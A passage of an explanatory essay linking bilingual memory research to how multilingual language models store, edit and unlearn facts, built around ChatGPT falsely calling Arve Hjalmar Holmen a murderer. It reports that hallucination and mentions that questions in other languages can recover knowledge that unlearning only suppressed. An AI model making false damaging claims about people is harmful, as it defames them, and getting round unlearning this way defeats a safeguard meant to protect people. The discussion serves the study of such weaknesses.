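# What bilingual memory research suggests about where language models keep knowledge

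## The question and the terms it needs

Bilingual memory research is the branch of psychology that studies how people with two languages store words, meanings and whatever they have learned through either language. French and Jacquet, in their 2004 review *Understanding bilingual memory*, date its serious beginnings to the early 1950s. One of its oldest questions is whether bilingual people have one store or two. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a single model usually handles many languages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, that Google's Gemini was trained on 140 languages. If someone corrects a wrong fact in such a model in one language, it is far from obvious what happens in the other 139.

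A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT for information about himself. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, but it gave his home town and the number and sex of his children correctly. The privacy organisation noyb, which describes the case in *AI hallucinations* (2025), took it to the Norwegian data protection authority.

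Suppose an engineer corrects the story in English by adjusting the model until its answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" no longer includes the murders. The engineer then tries a few English rewordings. If a user later asks the same question in Hindi, the model may give the corrected answer, or it may repeat the original story.

Which of the two it is depends on how the model stores the story. If questions in every language draw on a single record, and the engineer changed that record, the Hindi answer has changed too. If training on text in several languages left several records, the engineer has corrected only one of them. A less obvious possibility is that there is one record, but the correction changed only how English questions reach it.

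Courts and regulators are already dealing with errors like this, though not yet with the Hindi version. An American lawyer who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that Holmen could prove defamation, partly because the chatbot had shown the story only to him. In July 2026, however, a court ordered Google to defend a suit over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

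### Three questions in the word "where"

Asking where a fact is kept conflates three issues: number, form and route. Number means whether there is one record of the fact or several. Form means what the record consists of, which might be a remembered sentence, a picture or an abstract link between a person and an attribute. Route means the path from a question about the fact to the record.

Two people can give the same answer in two languages but store and retrieve it differently. Meera and Arjun are neighbours, both native Hindi speakers who get by in English. Asked in either language when the corner pharmacy closes, both say eight. Meera once saw the sign on the door. She has one memory, a picture, and a question in either language brings it directly to mind. Arjun has never looked at the sign. His aunt told him the closing time in Hindi and a colleague told him in English, and he remembers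 two sentences, each in the words he heard. He also retrieves what he knows less directly when asked in English, because the word "pharmacy" first brings the Hindi word to his mind, and only then the shop and what people have said about it.

Then the pharmacy starts closing at nine. Meera sees the new sign and says nine in both languages from then on. Arjun hears the news from his colleague, in English. The way he stored his two sentences doesn't force him to update the Hindi one, so if he never compared them, he would go on telling his aunt that the pharmacy closes at eight. A real Arjun would almost certainly notice the conflict and fix the Hindi sentence.

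Psychologists have long disagreed about how much behaviour can reveal about storage. John Anderson argued in the 1970s that behavioural data could not distinguish rival theories of how memory represents things. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support that conclusion, and criticised five fallacies in the argument. The difficulty with Meera and Arjun does not depend on Anderson's strong claim, because correct answers in two languages are consistent with either one record or two. Choosing between these possibilities takes further evidence, such as response times, patterns of error, or what happens after a change.

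### The vocabulary of bilingualism

Psychologists write L1 for a person's first or stronger language and L2 for the second or a later one. For Meera and Arjun, Hindi is L1 and English L2. Translation equivalents are words of two languages with the same core meaning, such as "dog" and the Spanish "perro". A lexical representation is what someone has stored about a word's form: its sound, its spelling, the language it belongs to. A conceptual representation is what the same person has stored about the thing or idea behind the word, for instance that dogs bark and have four legs. (A concept in this sense is less than a fact. Having the concept of a pharmacy does not tell anyone when the one on the corner closes.)

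The distinction between words and concepts matters because bilinguals may have a different number of stores for each. French and Jacquet report a strong consensus that the two levels are distinct, and the usual view is that both languages share one store of concepts. According to *How Mandarin–English bilinguals interpret qián/forward*, though, some theorists propose two stores of concepts that partly overlap. Researchers also argued for decades about whether word forms have one store or two, a debate known as SLOTS, for "single large or two small stores".

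A separate literature covers the route from a word to its concept. According to a leading theory, the revised hierarchical model, people in the early stages of an L2 take the kind of detour Arjun takes through Hindi. As *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* describes the model, the L2 word first activates its L1 equivalent and reaches the meaning through it, and a direct link from the L2 word to the concept grows stronger with proficiency. So a beginner and an expert could have the same concept, in the same form, and differ only in how they reach it.

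### What a language model consists of

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. It generates an answer by choosing a piece, adding it to the text and running again.

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, because English makes up so much of the training text. Tokens in other languages tend to be smaller, and Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German sentence that becomes 27 tokens. Hindi is normally written in the Devanagari script, so Holmen's name has different tokens in the Delhi user's question than in the engineer's.

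The model represents each token with an embedding, a learned vector (a list of numbers). Tokens with related meanings, such as "sweet" and "honey", tend to have embeddings that are close together. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96 but more in some models, according to an earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer has two main parts.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but changing "tired" to "wide" would make it mean the road. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so information about the chicken can reach "it".

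The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one grid of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second grid. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's learned numbers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Much of the research on editing facts focuses on them.

Both parts add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. If *h* is the vector that enters a layer at some position, *a* the output of attention and *f* the output of the feed-forward block, the layer does this:

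*h* → *h* + *a* → *h* + *a* + *f*

(Each part also rescales its input first, but this makes no difference here.) The running vector at a given layer and position is called the hidden state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) concludes that a hidden state can always be broken down into the sum of the earlier parts' contributions.

Given a text, the model's weights determine all these outputs. The weights are the numbers in the grids, which the model acquires in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and nearly all of a model's parameters are weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a user's prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network, so using the model does not alter its weights.

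### Similar processing, separate weights

The Holmen case shows why that last point matters. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and by noyb's account it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The search adds new text to the model's input, which changes the hidden states and the answer but not the weights. noyb's complaint is that the false information may still be in the model.

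The distinction also affects what one can conclude about languages. Researchers often look for shared meaning by feeding a model an English sentence and its Hindi translation and checking whether the hidden states in the middle layers are similar. Similar hidden states show that the model processes the two sentences similarly in those layers. But editing and unlearning change weights, and a model can use different weights to reach the same hidden state for two questions.

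Suppose a toy model has a lookup table with one row for Holmen's name in Latin script and another for his name in Devanagari, and both rows contain the same vector, which leads to the answer "murderer". The hidden state after the lookup is the same whichever name the user types. But if an engineer corrects only the Latin row, the Devanagari row does not change, and the Hindi answer stays wrong. In a second toy model, both rows contain a vector that only represents the man, and later weights turn that vector into "murderer". Rewriting those weights changes both answers. Comparing the hidden states just after the lookup would show perfect agreement between the languages in both models.

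Similar hidden states in two languages are some evidence of a shared record, because a record stored downstream of a shared vector will serve both languages. But the similarity doesn't show that the record is stored there. Dissimilar hidden states don't settle the question either, since a later layer might respond only to what the two vectors have in common.

### Editing, unlearning, suppression and erasure

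Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact and otherwise behaves as before. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a fact as a triplet, such as (Rome, "is located in", Italy), and an edit as a change from weights θ to weights θ′ that encode the desired triplet. It lists four standards for a good edit. Only the target fact should change (specificity), the edit should stay within a small part of the weights (locality), the new fact should hold when the wording or context changes (generality), and the model as a whole should work as well as before (robustness).

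Generality also raises the question of other languages, such as Hindi. In principle, a triplet belongs to no language, but an edit has to start from a particular string of words. The example in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) is the query "Where does Watts Humphrey work", paired with the answer that the editor wants. The Hindi version of that query could count as another rephrasing, which a good edit should cover, or as a separate item that needs its own edit. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) treat the version in the other language as something the edit should cover, and they don't use that version to compute the edit. If the new fact then turns up in that language, cross-lingual transfer has occurred. Cross-lingual transfer is the use in one language of something that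 a model learned, or that somebody edited or removed, in another.

Verma and colleagues warn that the layer where an editing method writes need not be the layer where the model stores the fact. A successful edit shows only that a change at that layer is enough to alter the answer.

In common, loose usage, unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while the rest stays. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose a much stricter definition in *Position*. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the part to forget. A procedure counts as unlearning only if the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. Under this definition, teaching a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain answers and overwriting a fact with another would all need different names.

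Suppose that, for a multilingual model, *F* consists of every English page with a certain claim about a person, and that Hindi pages with the same claim remain in *D*. A model retrained without *F* could still learn the claim from the Hindi pages. An unlearned model that repeats the claim in Hindi may therefore meet the strict definition. But the person wants the claim gone, whichever pages it came from, and this is the looser goal of most work on removing facts.

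Even the looser goal has a strong version, erasure, which removes the knowledge from the weights, and a weak version, suppression, which stops the model from expressing the knowledge but may leave the weights that carry it in place. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that suppression is popular because true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which takes substantial resources and can damage whatever else the model has learned. Suppression can act at almost any stage, including on the incoming question, the hidden states or the final scores for the next token. In an earlier dispute, for example, OpenAI was asked to correct a public figure's date of birth and, according to noyb, answered that it could not correct the data and could only "block" it on certain prompts.

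Suppression and deletion can look the same from outside as long as people ask the expected questions. One way to tell them apart is to try to recover the knowledge. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests whether supposedly deleted information can still be recovered from the network's intermediate layers. Others use unusual prompts, and Yoon and colleagues list questions in other languages among those that have recovered "forgotten" content. An English-only block on the Holmen story would be vulnerable to such questions. However, if the model can still answer in Hindi, that does not by itself show that the English record was only suppressed, since the model could have had a separate Hindi record and permanently lost the English one.

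### Why one change might seem enough

One might infer that a change made to a multilingual model in one language should be enough for all of them. Bilingual people, on this reasoning, have two sets of words and one set of concepts, and multilingual models have a shared meaning space, middle layers in which sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar hidden states. Verma and colleagues, who also begin from brain research on bilinguals, call the idea of a language-neutral store of facts, or "interlingua", a prevailing hypothesis about models. There is plenty of evidence for the premise about people, although *Within- and cross-language repetition priming in verb generation* notes that most of it comes from nouns. If the inference is sound, the engineer who fixed the Holmen story in English did not need to check it in Hindi.

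## How bilingual people store words and meanings

The idea that bilingual people have two sets of words and one set of concepts simplifies a long argument. Psychologists have disputed almost every part of this idea. They have disputed the single set of concepts least, and the engineer's inference depends on that part.

### Weinreich's three types

In 1953 the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three ways a bilingual person's words might connect to meanings. In the coordinate type, each word has its own meaning, so the English "book" goes with one notion of a book and the Russian "kniga" with another. In the compound type, both words share one meaning. In the subordinate type, a word in the newer language connects to a meaning only through a word in the first language, so "kniga" leads to "book", which leads to the meaning.

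Suppose someone who knows both "book" and the Russian "kniga" learns something new about books and adds it to their concept. A compound bilingual can use it in both languages because the two words share one meaning. A subordinate bilingual can too, because "kniga" leads to that meaning through "book". A coordinate bilingual who learned it in English would still have the old Russian concept.

Later psychologists tied the types to how people had learned their languages. *Models of Bilingual Representation and Processing* (Kroll and Tokowicz, 2005) defines compound bilinguals as people who learned both languages at the same time and in the same context, and coordinate bilinguals as people who learned them one after the other in separate contexts. Researchers never quite agreed on these definitions. In 1961 Wallace Lambert asked bilinguals to rate words and their translations on scales, such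 as how cold a house is. Compound bilinguals gave similar ratings to both words, as expected, but so did coordinate bilinguals who had learned both languages in the same culture. Only coordinate bilinguals who had learned them in different cultures gave dissimilar ratings.

So experience seems to have mattered more than the order of learning. But similar ratings don't show that the two words share one concept, because a person with two concepts of a house, both formed by living in the same houses, would also rate the words alike.

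### Naming pictures and translating words

Potter and colleagues (1984) compared two models by measuring how long people take to produce a word. In the word association model, which resembles Weinreich's subordinate type, an L2 word connects only to its L1 equivalent. In the concept mediation model, the words of both languages connect directly to concepts and not to each other.

In the word association model, an English speaker translating "dog" into French goes straight from the English word to "chien". To name a picture of a dog in French, the speaker has to find the concept, then the word "dog", and only then "chien". Potter's group estimated that the two extra steps take 200 to 300 milliseconds. People need that much longer to name a picture in their own language than to read a word aloud, and the group attributed the difference to the same two steps. In the concept mediation model, both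 translation and picture naming go through the concept, so they should take about equally long.

Translating words and naming pictures took about equally long, both for highly proficient Chinese-English bilinguals and for a much weaker English-French group. Potter and colleagues concluded that even weak speakers translate through concepts. However, Kroll and Tokowicz point out that the weaker group were motivated students about to leave for a study programme in France, and that the experimenters had picked words that novices tend to know well. Kroll and Curley (1988) and Chen and Leung (1989) later tested people who knew less of their L2. These learners translated faster than they named pictures, as the word association model predicts. The more proficient bilinguals in both studies took about equally long on the two tasks, as Potter's participants had.

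### Kroll and Stewart's asymmetry

Kroll and Stewart (1994) included both routes in the revised hierarchical model and gave the links different strengths. L1 words are linked more strongly to concepts than L2 words are. The link from an L2 word to its L1 equivalent is stronger than the reverse link, because learners keep using the familiar word to get at the meaning of the new one and have less need to do the opposite. Backward translation, into L1, can therefore go directly from word to word. Forward translation, into L2, has to go through the concept, so it should be slower and more sensitive to meaning.

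Their evidence came from three experiments on an effect called category interference. In the first, people named pictures more slowly when the lists grouped items by category, such as all the fruits and then all the animals, than when the lists mixed them. The explanation is that after several fruits, the concept of a pear also activates "apple" and "plum", so choosing the right name takes longer. In the second experiment, people alternated between naming pictures and reading words aloud, and the slowdown disappeared. The effect seems to arise only when someone keeps retrieving names from concepts, so finding it in a task suggests that the task involves meaning.

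In Kroll and Stewart's third experiment, fairly proficient Dutch-English bilinguals translated words in lists that were either grouped by category or mixed. Grouping slowed translation from Dutch into English but had no effect from English into Dutch. Kroll and Stewart inferred that translation from the second language into the first bypasses the concept.

Sholl, Sankaranarayanan and Kroll (1995), in *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*, found the same asymmetry with another method. English-Spanish bilinguals first named pictures and later translated words, some of which stood for things they had already named. Having named the picture helped them translate the word into L2 but not into L1. If picture naming exercises the concept, only translation into L2 seems to use it.

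Other researchers found that meaning affects translation in both directions. In *Forward and Backward Word Translation by Bilinguals* (1994), De Groot, Dannenburg and Van Hell reported that it affects backward translation, and that the two directions generally differed little. In *Nonverbal Context Effects in Forward and Backward Word Translation* (1996), La Heij, Hooglander and colleagues showed people a colour or picture next to the word they had to translate. If anything, related pictures and colours had a larger effect on backward translation, the opposite of what the model predicts. Their Dutch-English bilinguals were very similar to Kroll and Stewart's, according to Kroll and Tokowicz, so differences between the participants probably don't explain the conflicting results.

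The inference from the third experiment also has a gap. Kroll and Stewart found that grouping words by category had no effect on backward translation, and concluded that backward translation skips the concept. Wu and Juffs (2018), in *Revisiting the Revised Hierarchical Model*, proposed that it goes through the concept in two steps, and that grouping speeds up one and slows down the other. If seeing a run of fruits helps someone get from the L2 word to the concept of a pear 30 milliseconds faster, but makes them 30 milliseconds slower to choose the L1 name, the total time will not change.

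To test for the speed-up, they gave people pairs of English words and asked which of the two things was bigger. This task requires knowing what an L2 word means but not translating it. Young Chinese adults became faster in grouped lists, and so did native English speakers, once there were enough trials. Kroll and Stewart's null result is therefore poor evidence that backward translation doesn't use concepts. The speed-up doesn't fully explain the original pattern, though. The slowdown must also outweigh the speed-up in forward translation, which this task can't test because nobody has to produce a translation.

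### The dispute of 2010

In *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) argued that the model's problems went well beyond translation. They saw little evidence that bilinguals have separate lexicons (stores of word forms), or that they can access the words of one language without those of the other. They argued that links through which a word activates its translation would probably interfere with recognising the word, and that second-language words have stronger links to meaning than the model allows. The model also does not distinguish features of meaning that depend on the language from those that do not. Brysbaert and Duyck recommended starting again from computer models of how people process a single language.

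Kroll, Van Hell and colleagues (2010), in *The Revised Hierarchical Model*, accepted that the model needed several revisions. They argued in its defence that it addresses how learners connect new words to meanings and how their learning history affects this, which a model of word recognition cannot explain by itself. They also described it as fundamentally a model of how people produce words, which surprised their critics, who had been using it to study word recognition.

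The critics then did something unusually useful. Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010), in *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, went through 166 empirical articles that cited the model and recorded what each concluded. About half dealt with recognition, so they were not alone in their reading. They left out 36 papers by people involved in the dispute. The results for four of the model's claims were:

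| Claim | Articles | In favour | Against | Only mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 processing are asymmetric | 64 | 29 | 25 | 10 |
| Processing changes as L2 improves | 30 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| Both languages share a conceptual system | 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| People can access one language at a time | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Counting articles this way gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large one. Even so, the evidence on the asymmetry looks about evenly split, while the change with proficiency is well supported. Only one article counts against the shared conceptual system, but only eight count in favour, because most researchers assumed it and tested something else.

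There is also still evidence for the asymmetry. *Mental representation of words and concepts in late multilingualism* repeated the original design with native German speakers who had advanced English, and largely confirmed the predicted routes and translation times. The evidence suggests that backward translation relies less on meaning in some people and tasks, particularly early in learning. The stronger claim, that proficient bilinguals translate into L1 without using concepts, is probably false.

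### Are there two lexicons?

The main argument for separate lexicons came from repetition priming, in which a person who has just read a word usually recognises it faster the next time. But reading "chien" in a list of French words does not make people faster at recognising "dog" in a later English list. If both words belonged to one lexicon, some benefit should presumably carry over.

French and Jacquet answer that "chien" and "dog" look nothing alike, and that synonyms within a language don't prime each other in this way either if they look different. Nobody concludes that those synonyms belong to different lexicons. Another argument for separate lexicons is that when people memorise one list after another, the earlier lists start to interfere with the later ones, and changing the language reduces the interference. French and Jacquet reply that changing the topic, say from fruits to professions,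 also reduces it, and nobody concludes that each topic has its own lexicon.

The best-known single-lexicon account is the Bilingual Interactive Activation (BIA) model, a computer model of reading. In it, letter features activate letters, and letters activate every word that fits them in either language. The words then compete. For example, the English word "room" is also the Dutch word for cream. If Dutch-English bilinguals could switch off one language, they would read "room" as easily as any comparable word. If both languages are active, the two meanings should compete, and Kroll and Tokowicz report convincing support for this from many studies. Pelzl, Jończyk and van Hell describe a consensus around a fairly strong version of this view in *Second language knowledge can influence native language performance in exclusively native contexts*, although researchers often rely on a single 2002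 study to support it.

In the original BIA, language nodes resolve the competition between words by inhibiting those of the language that isn't in use. French and Jacquet object that these nodes are labels the designers added by hand, and that a lexicon divided by labels is no longer fully integrated. Dijkstra and Van Heuven's BIA+ (2002) keeps the single lexicon, adds sound and meaning, and handles the demands of the task in a separate component.

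The finding that both languages are active is weaker evidence for a single lexicon than it seems. Kroll and Tokowicz stress that storage and access are different questions. A person could have two lexicons and search both every time, which would produce the same competition over "room".

The one-lexicon and two-lexicon accounts of bilingual memory may be compatible. French trained a small neural network to predict the next word in 20,000 three-word sentences from two artificial languages of 12 words each. The words had no meanings, and nothing in the text marked where one language ended and the other began. The network still learned to represent each language's words in a separate cluster, although the patterns of activity for the two languages overlapped heavily. The clusters look like two lexicons, but a single network stores both languages.

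### How much meaning do translations share?

All the hierarchical models have a single store of concepts, and in diagrams "dog" and "perro" point to the same dot. This works for "dog" but is less convincing for words such as "freedom", which people learn from conversations and arguments that differ between countries.

De Groot, Van Hell and their colleagues represented a word's meaning as a set of features rather than as a single unit. In their distributed feature model, both languages draw on a common pool of features, and a word and its translation can share all, most or only a few of them. The model assumes a large overlap for concrete nouns and cognates (translations that resemble each other in form, such as "piano" in English and Spanish), and a smaller one for abstract nouns and non-cognates. It therefore predicts that people will translate concrete words and cognates faster, and that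 their associations to these words will be more similar across the two languages. De Groot and her colleagues found both effects in a series of experiments.

Overlap may not be the only reason. Abstract words also tend to have more possible translations, and choosing between them slows people down considerably. Tokowicz and colleagues (2002) asked Dutch-English bilinguals to rate how similar the words in translation pairs were in meaning. The bilinguals rated concrete pairs as more similar than abstract ones, as the model predicts, but rated cognates no higher than non-cognates. They also gave lower ratings to words with several translations. So the difference between concrete and abstract words probably involves meaning, but people may translate cognates quickly more because the words look or sound alike.

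The Sense Model, which Finkbeiner and colleagues proposed in 2004, describes partial overlap in terms of a word's different senses. A Spanish speaker knows "banco" as a financial institution, a bench and a shoal of fish. If the same person has learned the English "bank" only as a place for money, the two words share the only sense they know for "bank" but just one of the three they know for "banco". In the model, priming depends on the proportion of the target's senses that the prime activates, so a Spanish prime should help more with an English target than the other way round. The model also predicts that this difference will shrink when the task singles out one sense, such as deciding whether a word names a financial institution. It explains the asymmetry between the languages without assuming a weak link from L2 words to concepts.

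### Three words in one person's memory

Lucía grew up in Spain, learned English at school and now reads it comfortably. Three words she knows can illustrate what the models imply: "hotel", which is the same in both languages; "freedom", which is usually "libertad" in Spanish; and "sobremesa", the time people spend talking at the table after a meal, for which English has no word.

In the word association model, when Lucía reads "hotel" in an English text, she reaches the concept through the Spanish word. In the revised hierarchical model, she can also reach it directly, and at her level she probably does. In BIA+, the letters activate "hotel" as a word of both languages at once. The models differ only on word forms and the routes to the concept, which is the same in all of them. In the distributed feature model, nearly every feature of the English word's meaning is also a feature of the Spanish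 word's meaning.

"Freedom" is harder to represent in a model with one dot per concept. "Freedom" and "libertad" have to share a dot, but "libertad" is also the usual translation of "liberty", and English speakers don't use "freedom" and "liberty" interchangeably. With distributed features, the two English words can each share a different part of the meaning of "libertad". Lucía will probably be slow to translate "libertad" into English, either because the overlap in meaning is small or because she has to choose between two words, and we can't tell which from her hesitation alone.

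Lucía has the concept of "sobremesa" and the Spanish word, but there is no English word for the Spanish one to connect to. Her English friend Tom, who is learning Spanish, is a harder case for the word association model, because he has no English word to lead him to the meaning. He has to build the concept from an explanation or a few long lunches and connect the new word to it directly, which only more advanced learners are supposed to do. The distributed feature model explains his case better, because he already has the features (a table, a finished meal, talk, no hurry) and the Spanish word puts them together.

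So whether Lucía has one concept or two depends on the word. If her knowledge of a thing is attached to its concept, she could have shared knowledge of hotels across her languages but partly separate knowledge of freedom.

### What priming can and cannot show

Most of the behavioural evidence for shared meaning comes from semantic priming. In a typical experiment, people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word. They respond faster to "cat" if they have just seen "dog", and Spanish-English bilinguals also do so if they have just seen "perro", the Spanish word for "dog". Many experiments have found this effect across languages, including languages as different as Chinese and English.

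Priming between languages is often stronger in one direction. Keatley, Spinks and de Gelder (1994) found that among Chinese-English bilinguals, a word primed a related word in the other language only when the first was in Chinese, their first language, and the second was in English. They found the same with French and Dutch, so the difference in script was not the reason. Translation equivalents, however, primed each other in both directions.

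Cross-language priming is consistent with "dog" and "perro" leading to a single concept, which then activates the concept of a cat, but it doesn't establish this. Kirsner and colleagues (1984) used priming to compare five possible arrangements of a bilingual's words, from two wholly separate sets to a single integrated one. They could reject three, and the data fitted the other two equally well. In one of these, the two languages shared concepts. In the other, each language had its own network of words, with direct connections from a word to its translation and to related words in the other language.

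Priming shows only that activity can get from "perro" to "cat". The activity could travel through a shared concept or along a connection between two separate records. Meera and Arjun differ in the same way. A connection between Arjun's two sentences could produce plenty of priming without making them one record.

Covert translation could also cause priming between languages. Someone who sees "perro" may silently think "dog", and "dog" then primes "cat" within English. But priming still occurs under conditions that make translation unlikely, so most experimenters take it as evidence of some shared meaning. Francis (1999), in *Cognitive integration of language and memory in bilinguals*, reviewed this research and separated two claims that others had treated as one. The first is that the two languages use the same system for meaning, and the second is that the two words of a translation pair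 have the same meaning within that system. She concluded that the system is shared and that the meanings of translation pairs are at least partly shared. Priming alone doesn't show that the meanings are identical, because even partial overlap could produce it.

### Shared meaning in the brain

Brain damage can impair a person's knowledge of concepts in one language and spare it in another, which some researchers have taken as evidence of separate stores. Early brain imaging studies tested whether both languages activate the same regions. Activity seemed to be more similar in people who spoke both languages well. But one region could easily hold two separate sets of concepts, so later studies have examined the patterns of activity within regions.

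One method is to train a computer program to recognise a word's meaning from brain activity in one language, then test it on activity in the other. Buchweitz and colleagues (2012) and Correia and colleagues (2014), among others, have shown that this cross-language decoding can work. In *Shared lexico-semantic representations in bilinguals*, Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta (2026) used it with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Their 22 Spanish-English bilinguals read nouns and then completed phrases aloud, in separate blocks for each language.

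The meanings of translation equivalents carried over between languages about 100 to 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, and again in two later periods. The program could also identify which language the person was working in, from about 100 milliseconds for words that differ between the languages, and between about 300 and 450 milliseconds even when the word on the screen was identical in both. Shared meaning and information about the language were therefore present together. The result for singular and plural is less persuasive. That difference carried over from about 50 milliseconds, which is very early for meaning, and the program could have detected some of it from the spelling, because Spanish and English both usually form the plural with "-s".

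The most detailed comparison is in Chen's *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System* (2024). Six native Chinese speakers fluent in English read the same stories in both languages, for more than two hours in each, during functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels.

Chen represented every word in the stories by an embedding of 300 numbers. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, whichever language they belong to. For each voxel and each language, she fitted 300 weights that predicted the voxel's response from the embeddings of the words the person was reading. The weights describe which meanings the voxel responds to. To test directly whether the two languages share this pattern of responses, one can fit the weights to the English data and see whether they predict the responses to Chinese.

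They did, across much of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex. Chen also sorted brain locations into five groups by the kind of meaning they responded to most: family, communication, cognition, places, and numbers and names. In the averaged data, 81% of the locations that the model predicted well fell into the same group in both languages. If the groups were equal in size and the groupings in the two languages were unrelated, about 20% would match.

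To find out whether preferences changed within the groups, Chen subtracted one language's weights from the other's. If *β*(en) and *β*(zh) are a voxel's lists of weights for English and Chinese, and ‖*β*‖ is the length of such a list as a vector, the shift is

*β*(en) / ‖*β*(en)‖ − *β*(zh) / ‖*β*(zh)‖

Dividing by the length removes differences in how strongly the voxel responds overall, leaving only differences in which meanings it responds to most. A voxel that responds to places might, for example, respond more to "distance" in one language and "navigation" in the other. Measurement noise would also produce differences, so Chen looked for a direction of change that held across people. The main one ran from numbers and collections to actions and relationships. Some regions' responses shifted towards numbers in English and actions in Chinese, and other regions' did the reverse. The pattern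 was largely consistent across the six participants and appeared again when Chen replaced the embeddings with those of a multilingual language model.

The study has since appeared in the journal PNAS, and Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarises the result in similar terms: the two languages largely share representations of meaning, and each language shifts them. That fits the distributed feature model better than a model with a single dot for each concept. But Chinese was the first language of all six readers, so the shifts could reflect a difference between Chinese and English or between a first and a second language. The embeddings also explained a smaller share of the brain's response to English than to Chinese.

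Even the 81% figure doesn't show whether bilingual people keep one record of a meaning or a separate one for each language. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the groups are as broad as "family" or "places". Two neighbouring populations of neurons, one for each language, could respond to the same kind of meaning inside one voxel, and the scanner could not tell them apart.

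## How language affects what bilingual people recall and forget

The experiments on translation and priming used single words, but the Holmen story is a claim about one man. Supporting the engineer's inference therefore requires evidence about facts and events that people learned in one language and later needed in another.

Everyday experience suggests that the language of a question affects what bilingual people can recall. In *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues give examples from their own lives. One of them grew up in Moldova and can easily give a childhood phone number when asked for it in Romanian, but struggles to produce the digits in English. Another, who attended an Argentinian school, still knows the multiplication table by heart in Spanish but can't produce it in English.

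Psychologists use the term "language-dependent recall" when people recall better or recall different things because the language of the question matches the language of learning. A person who can't produce a phone number in English has failed to recall it, but a person who names a Chinese lake when asked in Mandarin and an American one when asked in English has recalled a lake both times. Much of the best-known evidence concerns different answers like these and provides little information about failures to recall.

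### Language as part of the context

The usual explanation is the encoding specificity principle, which Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson introduced in 1973. People store some of an event's circumstances along with the event, and a later cue helps to the extent that it matches what they stored. Godden and Baddeley (1975) had divers learn word lists either on land or under water. The divers recalled more words in the place where they had learned them, but Jaap Murre did not find this effect when he repeated the experiment in 2021. Godden and Baddeley also reported in 1980 that the place made no difference when divers only had to recognise the words. A recognition test shows the diver the word itself, so the surroundings are little help as an extra cue.

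On this account, language is one of the circumstances a memory can include. If everyone at a birthday party was speaking Russian, the memory of the party can include that fact, and a question in Russian then matches the memory slightly better than the same question in English. A single record of the party is enough to explain this effect. The account also suggests that the language of a question should matter less the more the question narrows down the possible answers.

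### Memories from two countries

Marian and Neisser (2000), in *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, tested the idea on people's memories of their own lives. *Language-Dependent Memory* (Marian, 1999), an earlier conference paper, describes the work in detail. The participants were twenty Cornell students who spoke Russian and English and had moved to the United States at about 14. They told short stories from their lives in response to words such as "summer", "doctor" and "snow". Each student heard eight words in a Russian interview and eight in an English one. The students believed the study was about storytelling, and none guessed it was about memory. Afterwards, they said which language the people around them had been speaking at the time of each event.

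In the Russian interview, students told an average of 5.15 stories from times when people around them spoke Russian, compared with 2.85 in the English interview. They told more stories from English-speaking times in the English interview, an average of 3.35 compared with 1.3 in the Russian one. Events at which people had spoken both languages came up about equally often in both interviews.

A second experiment separated two possible causes. A Russian word might bring back a Russian memory because somebody used that word at the time, or an hour of speaking Russian might put a person in a Russian frame of mind, much as being under water affected the divers. The experimenter held each conversation in one language but said half of the prompt words in the other. The language of the conversation and the language of the prompt both influenced which memories came up.

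The students told a story for nearly every prompt, whichever language they were speaking. They had agreed to tell the first story that came to mind, so the language of the interview affected which memory came first. It didn't make the others inaccessible, and the English interviews still produced many Russian memories. The Russian memories also mostly came from when the students were younger and living in another country, so speaking Russian could have reminded them of the place as much as of the words. The effect of the prompt language is harder to explain this way, because the conversation around the prompts did not change.

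The results for older immigrants are less consistent. Schrauf and Rubin found in 1997 that elderly Spanish-English bilinguals recalled events from about the same age, roughly 40, in both languages. Marian attributes this to their having lived with both languages for almost 40 years since emigrating, which made the date of an event a poor guide to its language. *Internal languages of retrieval* (Schrauf and Rubin, 2000) examined the language in which memories came to mind. Older Hispanic immigrants reported that events in their country of origin came to them in Spanish, and events in the United States in English.

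They could also distinguish these memories from others that consisted of images or ideas without words. *Internal languages of retrieval* concludes that the language of a memory is a stable property of it. If so, the same person can have some memories like Meera's picture of the pharmacy sign and others like Arjun's remembered sentences. But this evidence consists of people's reports of their own thoughts, and a memory could come to mind in Spanish because the person puts it into Spanish while recalling it.

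### One, two or many right answers

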